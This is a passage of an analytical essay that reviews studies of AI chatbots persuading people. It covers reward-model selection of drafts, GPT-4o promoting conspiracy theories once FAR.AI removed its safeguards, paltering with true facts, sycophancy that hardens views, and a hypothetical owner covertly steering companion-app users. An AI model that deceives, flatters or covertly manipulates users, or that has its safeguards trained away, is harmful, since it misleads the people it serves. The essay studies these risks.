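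The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but it may be the noise in people's answers. With a scatter of 15 points, many of the biggest shifts probably came from chance or an easily moved participant, so a model that imitates those conversations copies much that had nothing to do with persuasion. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes. It also compared drafts written for the same person at the same moment, so differences between people mattered less. El and Zou had more success with imitation on their simulated readers, perhaps because each message their models copied had beaten another on the same subject.

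Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because each model's drafts are similar, so the reward model has little to choose from. They also consider the gains they measured a lower bound, because their method never chose between drafts written under different prompts.

When a reward model chose among its replies, Llama-3.1-8B was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's commercial service. Their conclusion that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models is therefore only partly right. To escape a commercial provider's control, an owner would need an open-weight reward model that works as well, and the experiment didn't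 test one.

The training that changed the chatbot's own parameters did not make it measurably more persuasive, which is a problem for the owner in the companion-app story. The method that worked requires at least twelve drafts for every reply, which takes a lot of computing across millions of conversations. The owner could go further and use the persuasion score to retrain the chatbot itself, as *Implicit Beliefs* does with simulated listeners, but the British experiments don't show whether that works on people.

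Retraining may also matter less with newer models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without special training, using a prompt that asked them for information. The models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The earlier study estimated 15.9 points for its most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation, which is close to the models' result, although the studies used different control groups and subjects, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. An owner with access to a strong model can probably get most of the available effect by changing the system prompt, and would retrain mainly for concealment.

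### Do more facts persuade more people?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive worked largely by adding information to conversations. They had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims, and its counts for 198 messages largely agreed with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

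The researchers assigned prompts at random, so the experiments show that asking for facts and evidence makes a model more persuasive, but not that the number of claims is the reason. A model that cites more facts may also write longer, better organised and more confident replies, and any of these qualities could explain the effect.

Two of the study's results don't fit the explanation well. In the third experiment, prompting the model to stress how many other people agreed produced 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 for the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, the model should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive than with the basic prompt, but it was 0.9 points less. And when both models were told to use information, xAI's Grok-3 made about 35 claims and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved opinion by 15.5.

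The later contest with debaters came closer to directly testing whether information drives persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to the debaters' message length and typing speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, eliminating the AI's lead over debaters who had practised against it. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. These results fit the idea that information drives persuasion, but the limits changed message length and speed as well as the number of claims, and a clean test would vary only the number of claims.

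Even if the claims cause the effect, it isn't clear how. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. The difference matters to an owner because a companion that mentions one fact a day could work if each claim adds a little, but would be of little use if people are persuaded by the number of arguments.

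### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and they counted any claim that scored above 50 as accurate. By this lenient standard, 81% were accurate. The model's scores again agreed well with those of the two fact-checkers.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. Using the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by only 2.2 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations made them nearly 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

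False claims may be a by-product of this kind of persuasion and contribute nothing to it. A model that has to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes will run out of good ones. To see whether false claims helped, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. A comparison across all the conditions gives better evidence. Once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims brought no extra persuasion. In the later experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

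If true claims persuade as well as false ones, an owner doesn't need the chatbot to lie. The chatbot could mislead people by choosing accurate facts that all favour one side, which is known as paltering. A fact-checker checking each claim separately would find no errors. This is harder with conspiracy theories, because the chatbot has to assert or imply something untrue at some point.

### How much of the effect lasted

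One month after the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked participants who had talked to GPT-4o for their opinions. The effect of one set of conversations had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17 (36% of the original effect), and that of another from 8.99 to 3.75 (42%). The researchers take this as evidence of durable change. That is a fair reading, because an answer given out of politeness to a chatbot is unlikely to last a month.

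The same follow-up included people who had only read the 200-word message. The message's effect on them had fallen from 6.05 points to 3.00, close to the 3.17 points left from the first set of conversations. By then, talking to the chatbot had almost no advantage over reading the message, though this result rests on a single conversation with each person and a fairly small group of readers.

The debater study followed people for longer. After five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

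### From opinions to actions

An owner who wants votes, donations or protesters might be making a mistake by training the chatbot to change opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points over the control group in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. These are percentages of people, so they can't be compared with points on the opinion scale.

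The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, which is almost zero. Asking for facts and evidence was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that combined several strategies raised it by 23.7. The study could have missed a weak connection, because it compared few versions and the strategies differed only modestly in the signatures they gained. But it gives an owner no reason to assume that a reward model trained on opinions would also get people to act.

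Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. In a related test in the debater study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised much more money for the charity Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Can one chatbot do both?

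Nobody has publicly trained one model both to keep users and to change their opinions. In principle an owner could add the two scores together:

combined score = engagement score + λ × persuasion score

The weight λ sets how much engagement the owner will give up for a given amount of persuasion. If persuasive replies also bring people back, the owner gives up almost nothing. If they drive people away, the owner has to choose between a smaller audience (high λ) and a chatbot that hardly persuades (low λ). El and Zou used the same method to train models for votes and for social media engagement, but in separate runs, so we can't tell from their results how the two goals interact.

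Some evidence suggests that the goals are compatible. Participants in the British experiments stayed for seven exchanges, though they needed only two to be paid. In the fundraising test, people rated the AI as more enjoyable to talk to and more empathetic than the human fundraisers, and people in the debater study enjoyed the AI less when it was limited to short, slow messages. But all of these people had signed up for a paid study. Someone who opens a companion app to talk about a bad day at work may not welcome twenty-five facts about rail policy. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people will continue with demanding political conversations outside a survey.

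Velez and colleagues expect persuading users to conflict with keeping them. They argue that users may notice a chatbot that raises a political topic unprompted and use it less, and that open persuasion is more likely to provoke a backlash from customers. Their experiment doesn't show how many users would leave, since they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. They also changed only the system prompt, so a chatbot trained on both goals might learn less irritating ways to persuade. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, suggests this would be difficult, because annoying messages reduced engagement and polite ones risked boring people.

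The conflict between pleasing users and persuading them is probably smallest when the owner wants to mobilise people who already agree, because a chatbot can please them and urge them to act in the same reply. The results are also easier to measure, since the app can record donations and sign-ups made through it, much as it records returning users. To win over opponents, the chatbot has to disagree with users the owner wants to keep, and it has to be trained on changes of mind that the owner can barely detect.

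## Can a chatbot talk people into conspiracy theories?

The British experiments concerned political positions, which people can reasonably accept or reject. Conspiracy theories claim that powerful people secretly caused something. The evidence is usually against them, so they might be harder for a chatbot to argue for. Researchers first studied whether a chatbot could do the opposite and talk believers out of their theories.

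In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence in three exchanges lasting about eight minutes in total. A comparison group chatted with the model about a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral ones in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who had a debunking conversation ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true. Belief had not recovered two months later.

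Many psychologists had thought that people believe conspiracy theories because they need certainty or control, a need that facts alone shouldn't satisfy. These results suggest that many believers had never heard a good answer to the particular evidence they relied on. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers worked, the team also warned that the same technology might convince people of conspiracy theories.

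### An AI on each side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that warning in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. The software then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send between two and ten messages, and then rated the theory again.

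The researchers chose unsure people to make the comparison fair. If the AI had promoted theories to sceptics and debunked them for believers, differences between the two groups could have explained the results.

For the first experiment, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI supplied a version of GPT-4o that it had trained further to remove nearly all the safeguards. The system prompt allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with much the same instructions, and the third used it with instructions to make only accurate claims. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, from before to after the conversation.

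| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so these figures aren't comparable to the persuasive effects measured in Britain. The gap between the two randomly chosen groups is more reliable. In the first experiment it was about 26 points, so if two people were equally unsure whether the CIA killed President Kennedy, the one who talked to the promoting AI would typically end up that much more convinced than the one who talked to the debunking AI.

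The most striking published conversation is about "chemtrails", the theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals. The AI described classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air, and expressed sympathy for the participant's growing alarm. By the end, the participant wanted everyone to stand up to those in power. The participant's belief in the theory had risen from 49% to 99%, a much larger change than most people showed.

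Promotion also raised belief in theories that can affect how people vote or whether they get vaccinated. In the first experiment, belief rose by 20.5 points for theories about COVID-19 and by 13.6 for theories about rigged American elections. Debunking lowered belief in the election theories by 5.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero with 56 people split between the two AIs. In the 2024 study, which had more participants, debunking lowered belief in fraud in the 2020 election by 10.6 points. Promoting one theory also slightly raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned.

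### Ratings, large shifts and corrections

People preferred the AI that promoted conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, they gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking AI, and they rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. They didn't think it was more biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory and 0.37 when it debunked one.

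This is encouraging for the owner of the companion app. The AI changed people's beliefs and pleased them in the same conversation, which suggests that persuading users may not drive them away. But the promoting AI had an advantage, because participants had picked theories they already found partly believable. It was confirming a suspicion that the debunking AI had to challenge.

Very large changes of mind were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing lasting or consequential changes of mind. The rating scale could explain part of the difference, because people started at about 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise.

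Debunking also changed the posts that participants wrote to share, while promotion hardly did. Perhaps people entertain a theory privately before they are willing to repeat it under their own name. If so, a chatbot might increase its users' belief in a theory without the theory spreading much further.

The new beliefs were easy to correct. After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone who had talked to the promoting AI that it had misled them, and checked that they understood. A second AI, given the whole conversation, then rebutted the false claims one by one. This left belief 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second.

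Few victims of a real campaign would get such a thorough correction. It came within minutes, from the people running the study, and it addressed exactly what each participant had heard. Being told about the deception may have mattered as much as the rebuttal. In the story of the companion app, nobody tells the users that anything has changed, and an outsider trying to correct them couldn't see their conversations.

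### Safeguards and paltering

OpenAI's safeguards did not measurably stop the standard GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. It argued for them as readily as the version without safeguards, and the difference between the two versions' effects on belief was small enough to be due to chance.

Telling the model to be accurate helped much more. The rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.8, and debunking remained about as effective as before. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory at all, about 15% of the total. When the researchers read 60 of these, they found that the AI had often begun by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%:

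0.85 × 8.2 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.8

So when the AI did argue for a theory, having to be accurate reduced its usual effect by only about a third. The earlier version of the paper gives this reduction as 67%, but its averages imply that roughly 67% of the effect remained.

The researchers attributed the effect that remained to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An AI promoting the chemtrails theory could truthfully say that aircraft are used to seed clouds, that the American military secretly did this during the Vietnam War, and that inventors have patented ways to spray reflective particles from planes. It would leave out the ordinary explanation, that water vapour in engine exhaust freezes into visible trails, and let the listener conclude that chemtrails are real.

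An automated fact-checker scored the AI's claims from 0 to 100. Without the instruction to be accurate, the standard model's claims averaged 77 when it promoted theories and 89 when it debunked them, a loss of accuracy like the one in the British experiments. With the instruction, the averages were 90 and 91. In the quarter of promoting conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, almost the same as the overall average. This suggests the AI didn't need many false claims to persuade people, but the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random. Some theories have more true facts that look suspicious, and a few conspiracy theories turn out to be right.

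A later version of the paper adds a fourth experiment with four newer models, which brings the total to 3,996 American participants. When the models argued for a theory, belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people who talked to it. So a developer can make a model that resists instructions to promote conspiracy theories, but the other three models complied and were more persuasive than GPT-4o.

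None of these safeguards would stop a developer who wants a chatbot to spread conspiracy theories. The instruction to be accurate is a few sentences in a system prompt, which the operator can delete. Further training can remove refusals learned in post-training, as FAR.AI showed with GPT-4o, a model it doesn't own. A chatbot owner who rents the model has less freedom, because the supplier can cut off access or train the model to refuse, but the owner could switch to a more compliant supplier or an open-weight model. Safeguards mainly protect a responsible company's chatbot from people who try to misuse it, whereas in the companion-app story the company's owner is misusing the chatbot.

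### People who are not unsure

The people in the promotion experiments were probably among the easiest to persuade, because they had chosen a theory they half believed and had agreed to discuss it during a paid survey. The researchers measured belief right after a single conversation, when some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Because the correction followed immediately, nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

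The effects of debunking persisted for two months, but that doesn't show whether a newly adopted belief in a conspiracy theory would persist too. People who give up a conspiracy theory return to families and news reports that mostly agree with their new opinion, while people who have just adopted one will often be contradicted. They can also, however, find an online group that shares the theory.

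The experiments also provide no evidence about people who firmly reject a theory. The closest evidence comes from firm believers, and it suggests that persuasion depends on how much the belief means to someone. Costello and colleagues found that debunking lowered belief by only 5.8 points among people who said their theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 11 points. Debunking also worked less well on people who had little trust in AI or in institutions. Someone who thinks the moon landings were real may not be so attached to that opinion, but will usually have heard the evidence for it. It is hard to guess whether the lack of attachment or the knowledge of the evidence would matter more when a chatbot argues that the landings were faked.

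In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on a close reading of the 2024 study's transcripts to describe how committed believers resisted the chatbot. Many of the objections they quote were aimed at the AI itself and had little to do with its arguments. Participants called it naive or too trusting of official sources. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires", and some thought that liberals program all chatbots.

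Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with a chatbot may leave such people more convinced, and that an average fall in belief can hide this, but they don't measure it. The 2024 study estimated the effect for many combinations of age, trust, prior belief and other traits, and belief fell by 7 to 21 points in every group. If debunking makes some people more convinced, they are scattered individuals whom the survey questions didn't identify.

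This kind of resistance would be less of a problem for the owner of a companion app. A believer can dismiss a stranger's chatbot as a naive machine with liberal programmers, but it is harder to dismiss a companion that has remembered their sister's name for two years and has always taken their side. To keep believers loyal to a theory, the companion only has to agree with them, and they will then reject many corrections from elsewhere on their own.

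### New events

Most of the theories in these studies were old, and investigators had spent years collecting evidence against them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tried debunking new theories within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attack on Trump, half of Americans had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

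The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. They also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on questions and advice to wait for reliable information. The AI didn't increase trust in the official explanation of that attack, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one.

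The researchers later asked participants about other events. People who had discussed the attack on Trump with the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt, two months later, would stay hidden. People who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious than the comparison group about a church shooting in Michigan, but their general belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower.

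An honest chatbot is least persuasive in the first days after such an event because it has little evidence to cite, whereas a dishonest one can make evidence up. None of these experiments involved promoting a theory about breaking news, so we can only guess how much this would help a chatbot's owner. Those first days may be the best time to sway people, since many won't have made up their minds and no fact-checker will have published an answer.

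### What chatbots answer by default

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI which side to take. Without such instructions, popular chatbots usually argue against conspiracy theories. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots scripted questions about nine theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026). The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of answers to neutral questions, such as who killed Kennedy, and in 78% of answers to questions that assumed the theory was true, such as why the CIA killed him.

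Chatbots trained on users' approval tend to agree with users, so it is surprising that the chatbots in the audit pushed back slightly more against leading questions. But a single question from a stranger puts little pressure on a chatbot to agree, and companies have probably trained their models to handle the famous theories in the audit.

The answers varied a lot by subject. On the Kennedy assassination, all the chatbots tended to set out rival theories without choosing between them. FitzGerald and colleagues think this partly reflects real open questions about the case, but they also criticise the approach because it can lead people to other conspiracy theories. Rebuttals were most consistent for long-running theories, such as the claim that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. They were weaker for claims that Trump had staged the attempt on his life or rigged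 the 2024 election. Racist theories drew the most open disapproval. The researchers conclude that companies build safeguards selectively to avoid scandal, though they could only infer this from the answers.

The companies' design choices also affected the answers. Google's Gemini often refused to discuss elections and politics, while Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, was the most consistent at rebutting theories and citing reliable sources. xAI's Grok had an optional "Fun Mode" that joked instead of answering when asked whether Trump had rigged the election. It also sent people who asked about 11 September to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. xAI had made this mode playful on purpose, and that was enough to weaken its answers without any political aim.

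Tests of more recent chatbots have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In the same week, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and other false claims circulating online. Full Fact's subjects may have been harder, since a chatbot has to recognise a fake picture before it can debunk it. Some of the errors persisted after Full Fact had published its corrections, so a lack of published answers does not explain all of them.

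Repeating a false claim can lead some chatbots to accept it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated each of 100 false statements 50 times in a single conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the statements the first time and 18 by the fiftieth. Overall, it agreed in 12.3% of its responses. The newer models agreed much less often, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1% of its responses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 0.08%.

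These were mostly simple falsehoods, such as "All fungi are plants", which nobody has much reason to want a chatbot to agree with. The audits didn't test the different kind of pressure that comes from a frightened user who returns every evening with new evidence of a plot.

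## Does months of use persuade more than one conversation?

In nearly all the persuasion experiments described so far, people talked for a few minutes to a chatbot they had never used before. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a typical study of 1,035 people, measured beliefs straight after a single conversation and did not check whether the changes lasted. The owner of the companion app, by contrast, would have months to influence people who already trust the chatbot. If small effects add up, a chatbot that barely changes anyone's beliefs in one evening could change many people's beliefs in a year, but the owner would gain very little if the effects fade as fast as they arrive.

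### How small nudges might add up

Suppose a chatbot shifts a user's opinion by s points every week, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives from one week to the next. The total then grows towards a ceiling of

s / (1 − k)

In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, which is equivalent to keeping about 80% each week. At that rate, if a chatbot shifted a user's views by half a point every week, the total shift would level off at 2.5 points, and most of it would come in the first two months. If 95% remained each week, the total would level off at 10 points, and the user would take about a year to get near it.

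Real forgetting is less regular than this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, far more than a steady loss of 20% a week would leave. Part of the effect seems to last, and it could build up over repeated conversations. Other studies differ on how much lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats changed people's moral judgements and that the changes persisted, or even grew, over two weeks. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation softened partisan views, but most of the effects did not last.

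The size of the weekly nudge could also change over time. Users may come to trust a familiar chatbot and tell it things they would not tell a stranger, and it can spread an argument over dozens of evenings so that no single remark looks like campaigning. But people tire of repeated arguments, and they keep hearing other views from friends and the news. They may also notice which way the chatbot leans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned people that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning cut belief change by about half in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Users who noticed a retrained companion's lean for themselves might become just as wary.

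### Weeks with a friendly chatbot

Several experiments have followed people long enough to see trust and attachment develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an open-weight model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal calculations to push it towards a trait. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in getting closer to the user. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later.

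In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet people became sadder each week when the conversations ended, especially in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The odds that someone chose to say goodbye to the AI were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the most effusive ones put people off. Attachment might therefore keep people using a companion app after they enjoy it less, which would help an owner whose chatbot became less enjoyable because it made political remarks.

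One general belief also changed: after a month with the friendly versions, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious than after a month with the cold ones. A single session had no detectable effect, but those participants answered a month later, so an effect could have appeared and faded. Belief in AI consciousness is also a special case, because every conversation with a chatbot that acts as if it has feelings provides apparent evidence for that belief, but not for claims about taxes or vaccines.

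Half of the participants discussed British policy with the AI, which argued for proposals they picked from a list. Kirk and colleagues asked how much participants supported each proposal before and after discussing it, but their published results cover participants' well-being and feelings about the AI, not whether a month of these arguments changed anyone's political views.

People easily noticed when the AI remembered earlier conversations, but its memory had little effect on how much they liked it or how attached they became. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. So the habit of talking every evening may do more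 to build the bond than the companion's question about the job interview.

Flattery has a clearer effect on where people turn for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans either to use no AI or to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. By the end, people who used the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They felt more understood as the weeks passed, and were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral AI. But they spent just as much time with other people, so friends and relatives could still contradict the chatbot.

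A chatbot's influence within conversations can also grow over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a month-long study, people's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent reasoning did not improve. Agreeing during a chat is weaker evidence of persuasion than holding the same opinion a month later. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring opinions over time. In that study, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same model once a week for four weeks, and after each session they rated how far the conversation had changed their minds. But everyone talked to an AI, so the data can't separate its influence from whatever else happened that month, and people sometimes misjudge what changed their minds.

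### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the companion-app story, though they studied an assistant rather than a companion. In the summer of 2026, they gave 3,160 American voters an assistant with web search and a voice mode. They left it unmodified for four weeks while people got used to it, and trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of the voters had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The others kept the unmodified version, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

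The table converts the changes in opinion from the study's five-point scale to the 100-point scale used for the British experiments.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in points | about 1 | about 12 |
| Shift in a simulated vote on paying adults $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median length of the sentences naming basic income, in words | 54 | 212 |

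The hidden effect on opinion was barely distinguishable from zero, and the shift in the simulated vote could not be distinguished from zero. Seven weekly surveys also did not show opinions moving gradually in the intended direction.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately after it, while many in the other group had last seen an argument about basic income weeks earlier, if at all. When Velez and colleagues looked only at people who had talked about a suitable subject in the day before the final survey, the effect of the hidden persuasion was nearly three times the overall figure. Among those who had done so in the week before, it was less than twice that figure. The researchers didn't assign these groups at random, but the pattern is what we would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days.

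A bigger difficulty is that the chatbot rarely tried to persuade anyone. Basic income came up in an average of about two conversations per person over the eight weeks. People whose earlier chats suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they still averaged fewer than two and were no more persuaded. The experiment is strong evidence that an assistant under this instruction seldom has a chance to make its case, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a chatbot did so every week.

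A companion chatbot might get more chances to persuade. People tell it about lost jobs, illness and betrayal, and it could blame a secret elite for any of these without waiting for someone to mention economics. It would also be more likely to annoy them. Even with so few attempts, users in the experiment rated the assistant about 3 points out of 100 more biased than the comparison group did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the comparison group, but the researchers were paying them to keep talking.

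Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small. They followed up an earlier test, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly told it to be positive about the subject. About 60% of that effect remained after three weeks. This is close to the rate implied by the British results, in which 80% of the effect remains from one week to the next.

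### Does constant agreement make people more extreme?

A companion that agrees with its users could change their politics without arguing against them. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned them or one with no special instructions, while a comparison group talked about cats and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and health care.

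Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. The third experiment, which separated validation from facts, found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation made them enjoy the conversation. An owner could therefore use validation to keep people using the chatbot and selected facts to harden their views, at least among those who already lean toward the owner's position.

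Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophantic AI also affects personal judgement. Eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility.

In theory, months of use could make people steadily more certain. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can gradually become certain of something false if the chatbot is sycophantic. An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone gives a hunch a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true hunch as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles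 the odds, so after four the odds are 4 to 1 and the user is 80% sure. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement contained no information, and a user who knew that would still be at 20%.

In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people's certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and those with the sycophantic AI were not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. But they discussed careers, habits and relationships, and politics might be different. Rathje and colleagues measured political attitudes, but only around short conversations, so nobody knows whether the increase in extremity builds up, levels off or disappears by the next day.

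### Ten rounds with an extremist user

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, looked at how chatbots themselves change as a conversation goes on. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten systems: five general assistants from the large AI companies (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama-based assistant), the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, three companion chatbots (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), and Arya, from Gab, a fringe social network that far-right extremists have used.

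Two analysts played users who were curious about antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts. The analysts scored 1,800 replies on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 5 (endorsed or assisted harm).

Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 at the first reply to 2.1 at the tenth. Companions averaged 2.0 and general assistants 1.5. About one reply in thirty (54 in total) scored 4 or higher, and 33 of those came from companions. Among all the riskier replies, endorsing a conspiracy theory was the most common kind of harm. Nomi's score rose the most, by 1.5 points over the conversation, while Claude's did not rise, and Claude repeatedly steered users away from extremist ideas. Arya scored 4 or higher in 162 of its 180 replies and was about as bad at the start as at the end.

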